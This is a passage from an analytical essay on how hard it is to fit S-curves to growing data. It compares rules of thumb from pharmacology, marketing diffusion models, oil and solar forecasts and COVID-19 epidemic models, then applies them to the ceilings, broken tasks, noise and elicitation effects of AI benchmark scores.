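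### Do the rules of thumb hold up?

Tátrai and Várallyay propose the most generous rule. They call a prediction reliable once the latest value is more than a third of the fitted ceiling, provided that the early phase of huge overestimates has passed. They use "reliable" loosely, since they accept ceilings up to twice too high when the latest value is between a third and half of the fitted ceiling.

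A more serious problem is that the rule uses the fitted ceiling. If a fit is biased toward a ceiling of twice the current value, the ratio will be close to 2 however early the data end, and the fit will pass. For example, Tátrai and Várallyay fitted Brazil's data up to late March 2020 and obtained a ceiling of 5,288 cases and a ratio of 1.55, which put the country well past halfway. Brazil went on to record more than 30 million cases. The forecasts assumed that testing and social behavior would stay the same. Later waves broke that assumption, and the ratio could not have shown that this would happen. Sandberg and colleagues would trust the rule only where independent evidence fixes the ceiling, and perhaps not even then if the curve might be lopsided.

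The 2007 wording of Modis's rule has the same weakness. It requires data that cover half of the *fitted* curve, but a forecaster can't be certain that half the curve has passed without already knowing the ceiling.

Pharmacologists ask for much more. They face the problem when they relate the concentration of a drug to its effect, and side effects often prevent them from raising the dose far enough to see the maximum. Their usual formula is

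effect = Emax · C / (EC50 + C)

where C is the concentration, Emax is the maximum effect, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. Plotted against the logarithm of concentration, this is a logistic with ceiling Emax and midpoint ln EC50. Schoemaker, van Gerven and Cohen (1998), in *Estimating potency for the Emax-model without attaining maximal effects*, found that both parameters may be extremely imprecise unless the data show signs of levelling off. Their solution was to estimate the ratio Emax/EC50, which is the slope of the curve at very low concentrations. In eight simulations with different amounts of the curve cut off, this ratio was always less variable than either parameter alone. It corresponds to the constant L·exp(−k·t0) in the early growth of a test score.

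In *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?*, Gorelik (2020) recalls a stricter rule from a first job fitting drug models: the data should reach at least 95% of the maximum effect. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it agrees fairly well with Cook's simulation, where the ceilings fitted at that point were within 10% to 18% of the true values. It also agrees with the last row of the table above. The rule is nearly useless for forecasting when a suite will cross a danger threshold, because a suite at 95% of its ceiling has already crossed every threshold below that level.

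A forecaster who wants advance warning has to fit the curve after the midpoint but before scores reach the threshold. With nine scores on a 100-task suite, the latest at 73%, the estimated ceiling still has a standard error of 20 points, which is too large to tell whether scores will ever reach 80%. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths (2020)* reaches a similar conclusion from COVID-19 counts in Chinese provinces, where confidence intervals narrowed only as growth slowed.

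### Past the midpoint, the shape of the curve still matters

Everything in the table assumes that the true curve is a logistic. If a forecaster knows that the curve is symmetric, then passing the midpoint is very informative, because the ceiling must be twice the score at that date. A Gompertz curve is not symmetric. Its law of growth is

y′ = b · y · ln(L/y)

where b is a constant. Growth is fastest where the derivative of y·ln(L/y) with respect to y, which is ln(L/y) − 1, equals zero. That gives y = L/e, the 37% of the ceiling mentioned earlier. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, notes that a Gompertz curve grows faster than a logistic at low values and more slowly at high ones. A forecaster who assumes a logistic will therefore mistake its long, slow climb for the approach to a ceiling.

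The error can be large even with perfect data. In the table, the scores follow a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%, b = 1 per year and its midpoint at t = 0. The table shows the ceiling of the logistic that passes exactly through three of these scores. The first score is always at t = −1, and the second is halfway in time between the first and the last.

| Last score used | Date of last score | Ceiling of the logistic |
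|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0 | 53% |
| 69% | 1 | 77% |
| 87% | 2 | 90% |
| 95% | 3 | 96% |

A logistic fitted a year after the midpoint, when the score is 69%, has a ceiling of 77%, so it never reaches the 80% threshold that the real curve crosses six months later.

The opposite mistake, fitting a Gompertz curve to logistic data, gives ceilings that are too high. If the true curve is a logistic with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 1 and a midpoint at t = 0, the Gompertz curve through its exact scores at t = −4, −1 and 2 has a ceiling of 223%, even though the last score is already 88%. A forecaster would notice that a pass rate can't exceed 100% and cap the ceiling there. The logistic's ceiling of 77% is too low, but it looks reasonable.

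## What did technology and epidemic forecasters learn from the same problem?

Marketers, energy analysts and epidemiologists fitted S-curves to growth that was still under way long before anyone plotted AI test scores, and many of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Like AI forecasters, they had to choose a curve and estimate its ceiling from early data. They still disagree about how much can be forecast this way.

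### A close fit is weak evidence for a curve

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, counted 29 curves in the technology forecasting literature and sorted them into three classes by when the midpoint comes. They then simulated data from known curves to test whether a forecaster could identify the curve that had produced the data. Finding the right class was easier than finding the best curve. Sandberg and colleagues quote their conclusion that there is "insufficient evidence available in the time series data to permit model recognition", and that measures of fit alone are an inadequate guide.

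Real historical data give the same result. *Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, an Iowa State University thesis, compares six growth models on 22 cases of technological growth from several industries and on ten telephone companies' switch from electromechanical to computer-controlled exchanges. How well a model fitted past data was only weakly related to how well it forecast.

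Forecasters responded by holding competitions between growth curves. Peg Young ran one in *Technological growth curves* (1993) to find out which curves suit which data. Meade and Islam ran another in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), testing 17 curves on 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries. They scored each curve on its errors over the last 10 or 11 years of a series, which is a much harder test than fitting the whole series. Krakauer compared curves on five AI suites by how well they fit, which is closer to the kind of evidence that Meade and Islam found inadequate.

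Their remedy in 1998 was to combine the forecasts of several curves, and the combined forecast tended to be more accurate than the individual ones. This is harder to do when forecasting the date a score will cross a threshold. If two curves cross in 2027 and a third never does, the three curves have no average crossing date. A forecaster would have to average the predicted scores at each date and see when that average crosses the threshold, or report what share of the curves ever cross it.

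### Sales estimates that drift as data come in

Even a forecaster who has the right curve must still estimate its ceiling. Marketers have studied this with the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how people take up a new product:

N′ = (p + q·N/m)(m − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and m is the eventual size of the market. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly earlier adopters influence them. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic growth law, with ceiling m and growth rate q.

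Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that published estimates of m were often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last date in the data. They refitted the model to data on twelve innovations, gradually adding later observations. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimate of m rose by about 5% and that of q fell by about 10%. At that rate, the estimate of m would grow by about 43% each time the number of adopters doubled.

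Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales from a Bass model with a fixed market and fitted the same model to them, to rule out growing markets or a wrong model as the cause of the drift. The estimates drifted about as much as those from the real data. With the noise and sample sizes typical in marketing, the fit could put m 20% too low and q 30% too high. They traced the problem to data that contained too little information to estimate that many parameters. A growing population or a change in advertising could add to the drift in real cases, but when they tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the drift got larger.

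A forecaster can't correct for this just by raising every fitted ceiling by a fixed amount. In a follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found that the estimates drift in opposite directions depending on which way the true curve is skewed.

### Oil and solar power

Oil production is the best-known case in which the forecast midpoint kept moving later. The geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the total oil extracted follows an S-curve. Annual production is the slope of that curve, so it follows a bell curve that peaks at the midpoint. In 1956 he forecast a peak around 1970 for the United States and between 1985 and 2000 for the world.

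US production did peak in 1970, although shale drilling carried it past that level in 2018. The forecast for world production failed. Sandberg and colleagues collected later predictions and found repeated claims that the global peak was imminent, while production kept rising. Not all of these claims came from S-curve fits, but the forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil is finite.

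Oil forecasters didn't know how much oil people would eventually extract, which depends on prices and drilling methods. If two logistic curves match the same early data but one has twice the ceiling, that curve reaches its midpoint, where annual extraction peaks, one doubling time later. If extraction grows by 7% a year early on, a forecaster who assumes half the true total will predict the peak ten years too early. Each time the forecaster raises the estimated total, the predicted peak moves later.

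Official forecasters of solar power have made a similar mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, cites a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with forecasts from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook. The agency repeatedly predicted that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. The essay also describes how the UN kept predicting that steady falls in some countries' birth rates were about to slow.

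The energy outlooks are scenarios that analysts build from assumptions about policy and cost, so bias in a fitting procedure can't explain their errors. People also seem to expect a trend to bend at about the time they look at it. But the essay's examples are all failures, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, ran simulations and found that standard fits underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate and the noise were roughly unbiased, so he used them to simulate many histories, measured how far the fitted ceilings fell short, and raised his original estimate of the ceiling by that amount.

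He and his colleagues also compiled 120 histories of technologies and found that their growth was systematically lopsided. They used these regularities as a prior for new forecasts. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 was about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range ran from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. It was that wide even though the method drew on more than a hundred completed curves and its ranges held up well when the team tested it on past technologies.

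### Modis's defence of S-curves

By 2007, Theodore Modis, whose rule of thumb for errors in the ceiling appeared earlier, had done between 15,000 and 20,000 fits outside his simulations and had seen later data overturn some excellent ones. He argues that S-curves still work, provided that something is multiplying like a species, competing for a limited resource, and staying the same kind of thing throughout. He thinks an S-curve describes the Soviet Union better than the United States, because immigration kept changing the United States.

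He also requires "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occurred during the period the data cover. Marketers used to ask him what would happen to a forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He would ask how often competitors had done so in the past. The answer was always "many times", so the trend already included the effect of such launches, but it would not include the effect of a nuclear war.

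By this standard, a new training method doesn't excuse a failed AI forecast if several others arrived while the data were accumulating. But many AI test suites have only a year or two of useful scores. Few kinds of events happen in so short a period, so almost any surprise would count as unprecedented.

Modis also insists that forecasters state their errors with a confidence level. A 10% margin is less impressive than it sounds, he says, because it usually refers to 68% confidence, so about three forecasts in ten will miss by more. Even the size of the errors in the data can be hard to judge. When he returned to the US count of AIDS cases after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

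Modis defended his forecast for American Nobel laureates the same way. That forecast was 18% too low, and Golden and Zantek published a paper on its inaccuracy in 2004. Modis replied that he had simply been unlucky, and that 18% was within the margin his error tables give at 95% confidence for data points uncertain by 10%.

The reply is statistically fair. If errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them are below 20%, an error of at least 18% should occur about once in 13 forecasts, so a single one doesn't refute the method. But a forecast with such a wide margin of error is hard to confirm. The error was also in the same direction as the bias Modis had already tried to correct. And it is unclear what limited resource American laureates would be using up, since committees award new prizes every year.

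Modis leaves much to the forecaster's judgement. He fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. The right curve depends on whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon or a permanent one, and the forecaster can't tell that from the revenue figures.

His view of what happens after a curve levels off may matter more for AI. He holds that one S-curve tends to begin where the last one ends, as new technologies replace old ones, and that a large S-curve can consist of a series of smaller ones. Astral Codex Ten reads the airspeed record this way. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits. A better technology then took over each time, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h.

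According to Modis, one growth curve succeeds another most smoothly when the new curve is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. Suppose that two training methods follow this timing, and each adds 50 points to a test suite's score along a logistic with k = 1 per year. Growth peaks at about 12.5 points a year, falls to about 5 when the score reaches 50%, and then climbs back to 12.5. A single logistic drawn through that 50% score and two earlier scores, spaced 2.8 years apart, has a ceiling of 53% instead of the actual 100%. The second method has contributed less than 3 points by the time the score reaches 50%, so the forecaster would need to know about it from a source other than the scores.

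### An epidemic model with a tipping point

Epidemiologists can better explain why their curves rise and fall. Infected people infect others, and growth slows when fewer people are left to catch the disease or when people have less contact. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether knowing this is enough to predict when an epidemic will peak.

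They started from the standard model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people (those who have recovered or died), and added a fourth group for susceptible people in lockdown. Four rates govern the model:

- Infection occurs at rate β when nobody is confined.
- Infected people recover or die at a combined rate r + μ.
- Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q.
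- Confined people leave it at rate p, because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules.

While only a small share of the population has caught the disease, the share of people not in confinement t days after the lockdown begins is

u(t) = (p + q·exp(−(p + q)t)) / (p + q)

and the number of infected people grows at the rate β·u(t) − (r + μ). At the start, u is 1 and growth is at its fastest. As people enter confinement, u falls toward p/(p + q). If β·p/(p + q) is less than r + μ, growth eventually turns negative and the epidemic peaks. Otherwise, growth only slows to a lower exponential rate, and the epidemic continues until it runs short of people to infect.

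The curve bends whether a lockdown will stop an epidemic or only slow its growth, so Castro and colleagues warn that a visible slowdown doesn't prove the epidemic will stop. They also point out that a logistic or Gompertz curve can't represent an epidemic that slows but keeps growing, because those curves always level off toward a ceiling. Fitting one therefore assumes that growth will stop.

The table uses their typical values for Spain (β = 0.425, q = 0.062 and r + μ = 0.021 per day) and varies only the rate at which people leave confinement.

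| Rate of leaving confinement, p (per day) | Share eventually unconfined | Peak, days after lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 54 |
| 0.002 | 3.1% | 62 |
| 0.003 | 4.6% | 87 |
| 0.004 | 6.1% | lockdown alone never causes one |
| 0.007 (typical value for Spain) | 10.1% | lockdown alone never causes one |

After 18 days, the case counts for p = 0.003 and p = 0.004 differ by only 1.5%. No health ministry counts cases that accurately, yet with one value the epidemic peaks within three months and with the other the lockdown fails to stop it.

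### Spain's first wave

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the daily number of active cases in Spain from March 1 to March 29, 2020. They took March 11, when schools and universities closed, as the start of confinement. They used Bayesian updating to find the whole range of parameters compatible with the data, rather than a single best set.

The model matched the past well, but the 95% range of its forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26% of the cases compatible with past data and only slowed its growth in the other 74%.

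Active cases peaked around April 18. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it gave a peak a 26% chance and assumed conditions that then changed. On March 30, the day after the data ended, Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have played an important part in stopping the spread, so nobody knows what would have happened without it.

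Data from after the peak was of limited help. A fit to data through April 18 had a narrower range, but the actual counts departed from its most likely path about two weeks later. A fit to data through May 9 still left about three months of uncertainty over when cases would fall below 1,000.

### Why error-free data didn't solve the problem

Spain's patchy testing does not fully explain why the forecasts varied so widely. Castro and colleagues generated artificial case counts from their own model, with no noise or missing days, using parameters for which the lockdown fails. They then fitted the model to the growing phase. The forecasts compatible with these data still varied widely, and 3% of them had the lockdown succeeding. In further tests, adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

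The forecasts diverge because small differences in the growth rate compound. If two fits differ by one percentage point in daily growth, their case counts are about 35% apart after 30 days and 82% apart after 60.

The experiment is good evidence of weak identifiability, but the paper's claim that a turning point "cannot be precisely forecast" depends on the method and the time span. The fitting method still allowed for noise of unknown size, as any method for real data must. If the counts were perfect and the equations were known to be right, a few days of data would in principle determine the parameters, just as three exact scores determine a logistic. Clean data may also have helped answer whether the lockdown would work, where the real data had left the odds at 26 to 74.

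Chance also limits how precisely small outbreaks can be forecast. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* assumes that the forecaster knows the true rates exactly. Even then, in a simple model of an outbreak that is dying out, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the average unless people stop being infectious more than about 2.4 times as fast as they infect others.

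Specialists were not surprised by Castro and colleagues' findings. In Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, Samir Bhatt of Imperial College London said that the unpredictability was not new, but that highlighting it during the crisis was valuable. David Dowdy of Johns Hopkins University thought that no COVID-19 model should project more than a few weeks ahead.

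Manrubia, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads* that researchers can collect better data and build more realistic models, but can't remove the sensitivity to small differences in parameters. They also have great trouble predicting how people will react. Manrubia's example is a 22-parameter model of Illinois. When the state had only 19 cases, the model's developers correctly warned that infections would grow exponentially without a quick stay-at-home order, and the governor issued one. Their later forecasts failed when students who had tested positive went to parties and classes.

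### Logistic forecasts of COVID-19

Other researchers fitted a logistic curve directly, without modeling how the disease spreads. In *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used data up to June 16, 2020, when the world had about 8 million reported cases. They predicted that the global outbreak would peak in late October, with 14.12 million people infected in total. According to *Exploratory analysis of COVID-19 propagation using logistic model* (2025), the count had passed 772 million by the end of 2023, which is about 55 times the forecast.

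The predicted total was 1.8 times the current count, close to the factor of two that early fits tend to drift toward. It also depended partly on assumptions about timing. Wang and colleagues first fitted a logistic to find the date of fastest growth. If that date was still ahead, they assumed the outbreak would take three times as long to reach its maximum as to reach that date. If it had passed, they assumed the maximum would come 20 days after the current day. They gave the resulting ceiling to Prophet, an automatic forecasting program, which drew the rest of the curve. They acknowledged that the whole forecast depended on the outbreak following one complete logistic.

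A logistic can predict one wave of an epidemic accurately and still miss the waves that follow. Deif and El-Naggar (2021), in *Modeling the COVID-19 spread, a case study of Egypt*, report that their model predicted the peak and size of the country's first wave very accurately. By the time the journal returned their manuscript for revision, a second wave had arrived and they had to redo the study. The two waves are another example of Modis's succession of S-curves, on a scale of months.

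The logistic also gave low ceilings in a 2020 study of 187 countries, *Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method*, where it generally predicted smaller epidemics than a model based on how infection spreads. By contrast, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* warns that models that assume continued exponential growth can greatly overestimate the size of an epidemic if they leave out interventions and changes in behavior. Such forecasts can also turn out wrong because people act on them. The paper adds that the dire early estimates probably helped to bring about the international response.

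Forecasters have often recognized turning points only in hindsight. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits a flexible S-curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The method could detect the outbreak's three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. With data up to May 25, a day after the third turning point, it estimated the size of the second wave at 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and it later settled at about 249, just above the original range.

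The best counterexample comes from Shanghai in 2022. The forecast in *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown*, finished on April 10, correctly put the turning point on April 13. But three days is within the short horizon that Castro and colleagues allow, and a single success could be luck.

Outside knowledge can extend that horizon. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, the estimated size of the epidemic stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop sharply from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. The forecasters could not have got this limit from the case counts.

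### What carries over to test scores

Epidemic forecasters know that infections cause more infections, and they know roughly how many people there are to infect. Sandberg and colleagues give 1 − 1/R0 as the share of a population that must catch a disease, in the simplest case, before it stops spreading freely. R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. Wang and colleagues cite an R0 of 2.28 for COVID-19, which gives 56%, or more than four billion people. Their logistic curve gave a total of 14 million cases. The reported total of 772 million is far from both, even allowing for the many unreported infections. Knowing how the disease spreads gave forecasters a ceiling, but lockdowns, behavior and new waves changed the path toward it and determined when the turning points came.

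AI forecasters have better information about the ceiling because they know the maximum score and can inspect the tasks. The maximum also limits errors in the predicted score, though not in the predicted crossing date, whereas errors in predicted case counts can grow without limit.

The AI forecaster knows much less about growth than the epidemic forecaster does. Solving one task doesn't cause a model to solve the next the way one infection causes another, so Modis's first condition, that something must be multiplying, has no clear counterpart in a pass rate. There is also no agreed equation to replace the epidemic model. Under the logistic growth law, the gain in points depends on the current score, but the next model's score depends on its training, its elicitation and the difficulty of the remaining tasks.

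A slowdown in scores is therefore at least as ambiguous as the one in Spain's case counts. Progress may be approaching a ceiling, pausing between two training methods, or continuing at a lower rate that will still carry the score past the threshold. The epidemic forecasters who handled such ambiguity best used facts from outside the curve, such as the mosquito season. For a test, the most accessible outside facts are how many tasks are easy, hard or impossible.

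## How do the test's own tasks shape the curve?

*Zipbench* (2026) plots success rate against task difficulty for 20 models on each of four suites. Every model succeeds on most easy tasks, but its success rate drops around some level of difficulty, and it rarely succeeds beyond that. A model's pass rate is therefore roughly the share of tasks easier than that level. So the curve of scores over time depends on how difficult the designers made the tasks, as well as on how fast AI improves.

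### Why steady progress can give an S-curve

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make this idea precise. They place each task on a scale of difficulty, and the suite's score is the average of the model's success rates at those points. If a model solves every task below its ability A and none above it, that average is F(A), the share of tasks easier than A. Suppose that the best models' ability starts at a and rises by g every year:

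score(t) = F(a + g·t)

points gained per year = g · f(a + g·t)

Here f is the density of tasks at a given difficulty. Since g is constant, the score climbs fastest when ability passes the level where tasks are most concentrated. Scores follow an S-curve if the difficulties form a bell shape, and a straight line until the tasks run out if the difficulties are evenly spread.

If F is a logistic with center D and spread s, the result is the same logistic in calendar time derived earlier from Ho and colleagues' model, with midpoint (D − a)/g and growth rate g/s. The test's designers choose D and s, so halving the spread of difficulty doubles the growth rate for the same progress in AI. They also determine the ceiling, which is the share of tasks that a model can solve at all.

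The same model can be near the top of the curve on one test and near the bottom on another, even when both are mathematics suites from the same research group, Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 3% on the suite Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which they built from 68 problems that were open in August 2026.

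Real suites often have tasks spread unevenly across the range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated task difficulties for 25 suites from records of which models solved which tasks. In 10 of them, tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. Many suites also have gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if models improve only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the score may not change, however often testers repeat the test.

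### A pause at 60%

Suppose that 60% of a suite's tasks are easy and 40% are much harder. Each group follows a logistic with k = 2 per year, but the hard group's midpoint comes four years after the easy group's:

score(t) = 60% · σ(2t) + 40% · σ(2(t − 4))

A forecaster fits two curves to the five yearly scores up to t = 2. One is a logistic with a free ceiling. The other is a logistic with its ceiling fixed at 100%, so it is a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds.

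| t (years) | Actual score | Free ceiling | Ceiling fixed at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| −1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 3 | 65% | 61% | 91% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% | 97% |
| 5 | 95% | 61% | 99% |

The free fit matches all five scores almost perfectly and puts the ceiling at 61%. The latest score is 98% of that ceiling, so the fit passes even the strict 95% rule from drug modeling. The fit predicts that the score will never reach 80%, but the score reaches 80% two years later. Ability rises at the same rate throughout, but the score gains only about 3.5 points a year around t = 2, down from 30 at t = 0.

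Fixing the ceiling at 100% gives the opposite error. That curve crosses 80% at t = 2.3, about 1.7 years too early. But it fits the data badly, which should make the forecaster suspicious.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns against mistaking such a pause for saturation. It calls a test stagnant if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated only if those scores are also close to the test's ceiling. Stagnant tests have started to separate models again after new methods arrived, such as training models to reason.

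Their numerical index can't distinguish a pause from a ceiling, however, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. If the top five models scored between 58% and 60% on a 100-task suite, the index would be 0.99 out of 1. Someone has to look at the unsolved tasks to find out which one 60% is.

### Does setting the ceiling at 100% solve the problem?

Fixing the ceiling at 100% removes one unknown, which avoids the problem of many different pairs of ceiling and midpoint fitting the scores equally well. But the true maximum may be lower. If the ceiling is L and the score is p, then ln(p/(L − p)) rises in a straight line. This is the ordinary log-odds when L is 100%.

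| Score p | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 85% | Difference in years at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| 84% | 1.66 | 4.43 | 1.39 |

Lowering the assumed ceiling from 100% to 85% hardly changes the log-odds (measured relative to the ceiling) at a score of 20%, but doubles them at 80%. A forecaster who starts from a score of 20% and assumes a ceiling of 100% expects a score of 80% in 1.4 years. With a ceiling of 85% and the same growth rate, reaching 80% takes 2.0 years, and the score never reaches 90%.

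Fixing the ceiling doesn't make the midpoint easy to estimate. Ho and colleagues, whose model assumes a maximum of 100%, think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest suites, where most scores were still on the flat lower part of the curve. Overestimating a suite's difficulty makes its estimated midpoint too late.

### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a formula that gives every task its own floor and ceiling:

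P(correct) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the curve's steepness. The floor c is roughly the chance of guessing right, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. The suite's ceiling is the average of d over its tasks. If 5% of the tasks have a wrong key and strong models always answer correctly, the ceiling is 95%.

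Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and about 19,000 questions from seven suites. They flagged 874 questions (4.6%) on which stronger models agreed with the answer key less often than weaker models did. A panel of AI judges found that the key was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions, compared with 3% of the rest.

A low d can also mean that a question is still too hard for every model tested. As with a whole suite, the response pattern for a single task may therefore not show whether the task is impossible or just unsolved so far.

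### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

Forecasters can choose from at least three figures for the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, which suggests a ceiling of 90–95%. In a review of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI reports that, in its own runs, at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks.

The lowest figure follows from an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the reviewed tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite. One task's tests, for example, require a specific function name that is missing from the problem description. If all the flawed tasks were impossible, the ceiling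 would be at most 84%.

The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. That gain implies a growth rate of 0.7 per year if the ceiling is 100%, but 2.5 per year if the ceiling is 83.6%. The choice of ceiling therefore changes the estimated speed of past progress as well as the forecast.

Even 84% isn't a firm limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one task showed that it knew of the required parameter from the software's release notes. The code and its fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training, which can let it pass a test that a correct solution would fail.

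OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that suite too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, exceeding the 70% ceiling that would apply if no broken task could be passed. Some flaws make a task easier, because incomplete solutions can pass lax tests. An error rate is therefore a poor basis for estimating the ceiling unless the auditors also record whether each error raises or lowers the score.

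### Two maxima for RE-Bench

Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling for RE-Bench at 1.67. Epoch AI's survey review lists estimated maximum scores from 1.25 to 2.53 for the benchmark's seven tasks, with an average of 1.82.

The disagreement over the ceiling matters little for a threshold of 1. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. With k = 2 per year, rising from there to 1 takes 0.48 years if the ceiling is 1.67 and 0.44 years if it is 1.82, a difference of about two weeks. For a threshold of 1.5, which is much closer to both ceilings, the difference is three months.

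Changes in the set of tasks can matter more. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The average maximum for those five is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two tasks the testers left out.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath Tier 4 began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private and used for scoring. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to henry's 2026 article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI suggested on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved before.

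The share of tasks that at least one model has solved is a useful lower bound on the ceiling late in a test's life, as with SWE-bench Verified, but early on it just rises with the best score. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 31% and that all models together had solved 17 of the 48 problems, or 35%. The next record, reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, was 38%, so a forecaster could not have found the ceiling from the January count.

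The test also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. That left 43, of which 41 are private. On the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

The record of 38% on the old version was 18 of 48 problems. If the model had failed all seven removed problems, its score on the rest would be 18 of 41, or 44%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems and could now solve them, it would score 30 of 41, or 73%. The revision could explain much of the jump to 83%, but not all. Anyone who fits a single curve to the old and new scores counts the whole jump as progress in AI.

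### Noise in the scores

Each problem in a 48-problem suite is worth 2.1 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19%, with a standard error of 6 points. Epoch marked three of that model's 48 answers wrong because of repeated connection failures. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

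On questions with four options, random guessing sets a floor of about 25%, so a score of 30% is only 6.7% of the way from the floor to 100%. The log-odds are −2.64 for 6.7% and −0.85 for 30%. At k = 2 per year, a forecaster who ignores the floor therefore expects the midpoint in five months instead of 16. The score at the midpoint is 62.5%, halfway between the floor and the ceiling, rather than 50%.

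Frontier scores add another bias because they can only rise. Suppose five models each have a true pass rate of 20% on a 48-task suite. The standard error is 5.8 points, so the best of the five will score about 27% on average, and that becomes the frontier score. Later models with true pass rates of 22% or 25% will often fail to beat it. The frontier score then stays flat while models improve, and a free fit can put the ceiling close to that flat stretch.

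Elicitation can matter more than all of this. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the test organizer's standard setup and 99.9% with a different one. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and k = 2 per year would take more than three years to rise from the first score to the second.

Testers also change their methods over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on FrontierMath. In February 2026, it upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results. A forecaster who kept both sets of results would see a jump in scores that came from the new setup rather than from better models.

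### Can the data choose the curve?

Krakauer compared curves on five suites using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a curve fits and adds two points for every parameter. A lower total is better. Both S-curves had four parameters, and the line had two.

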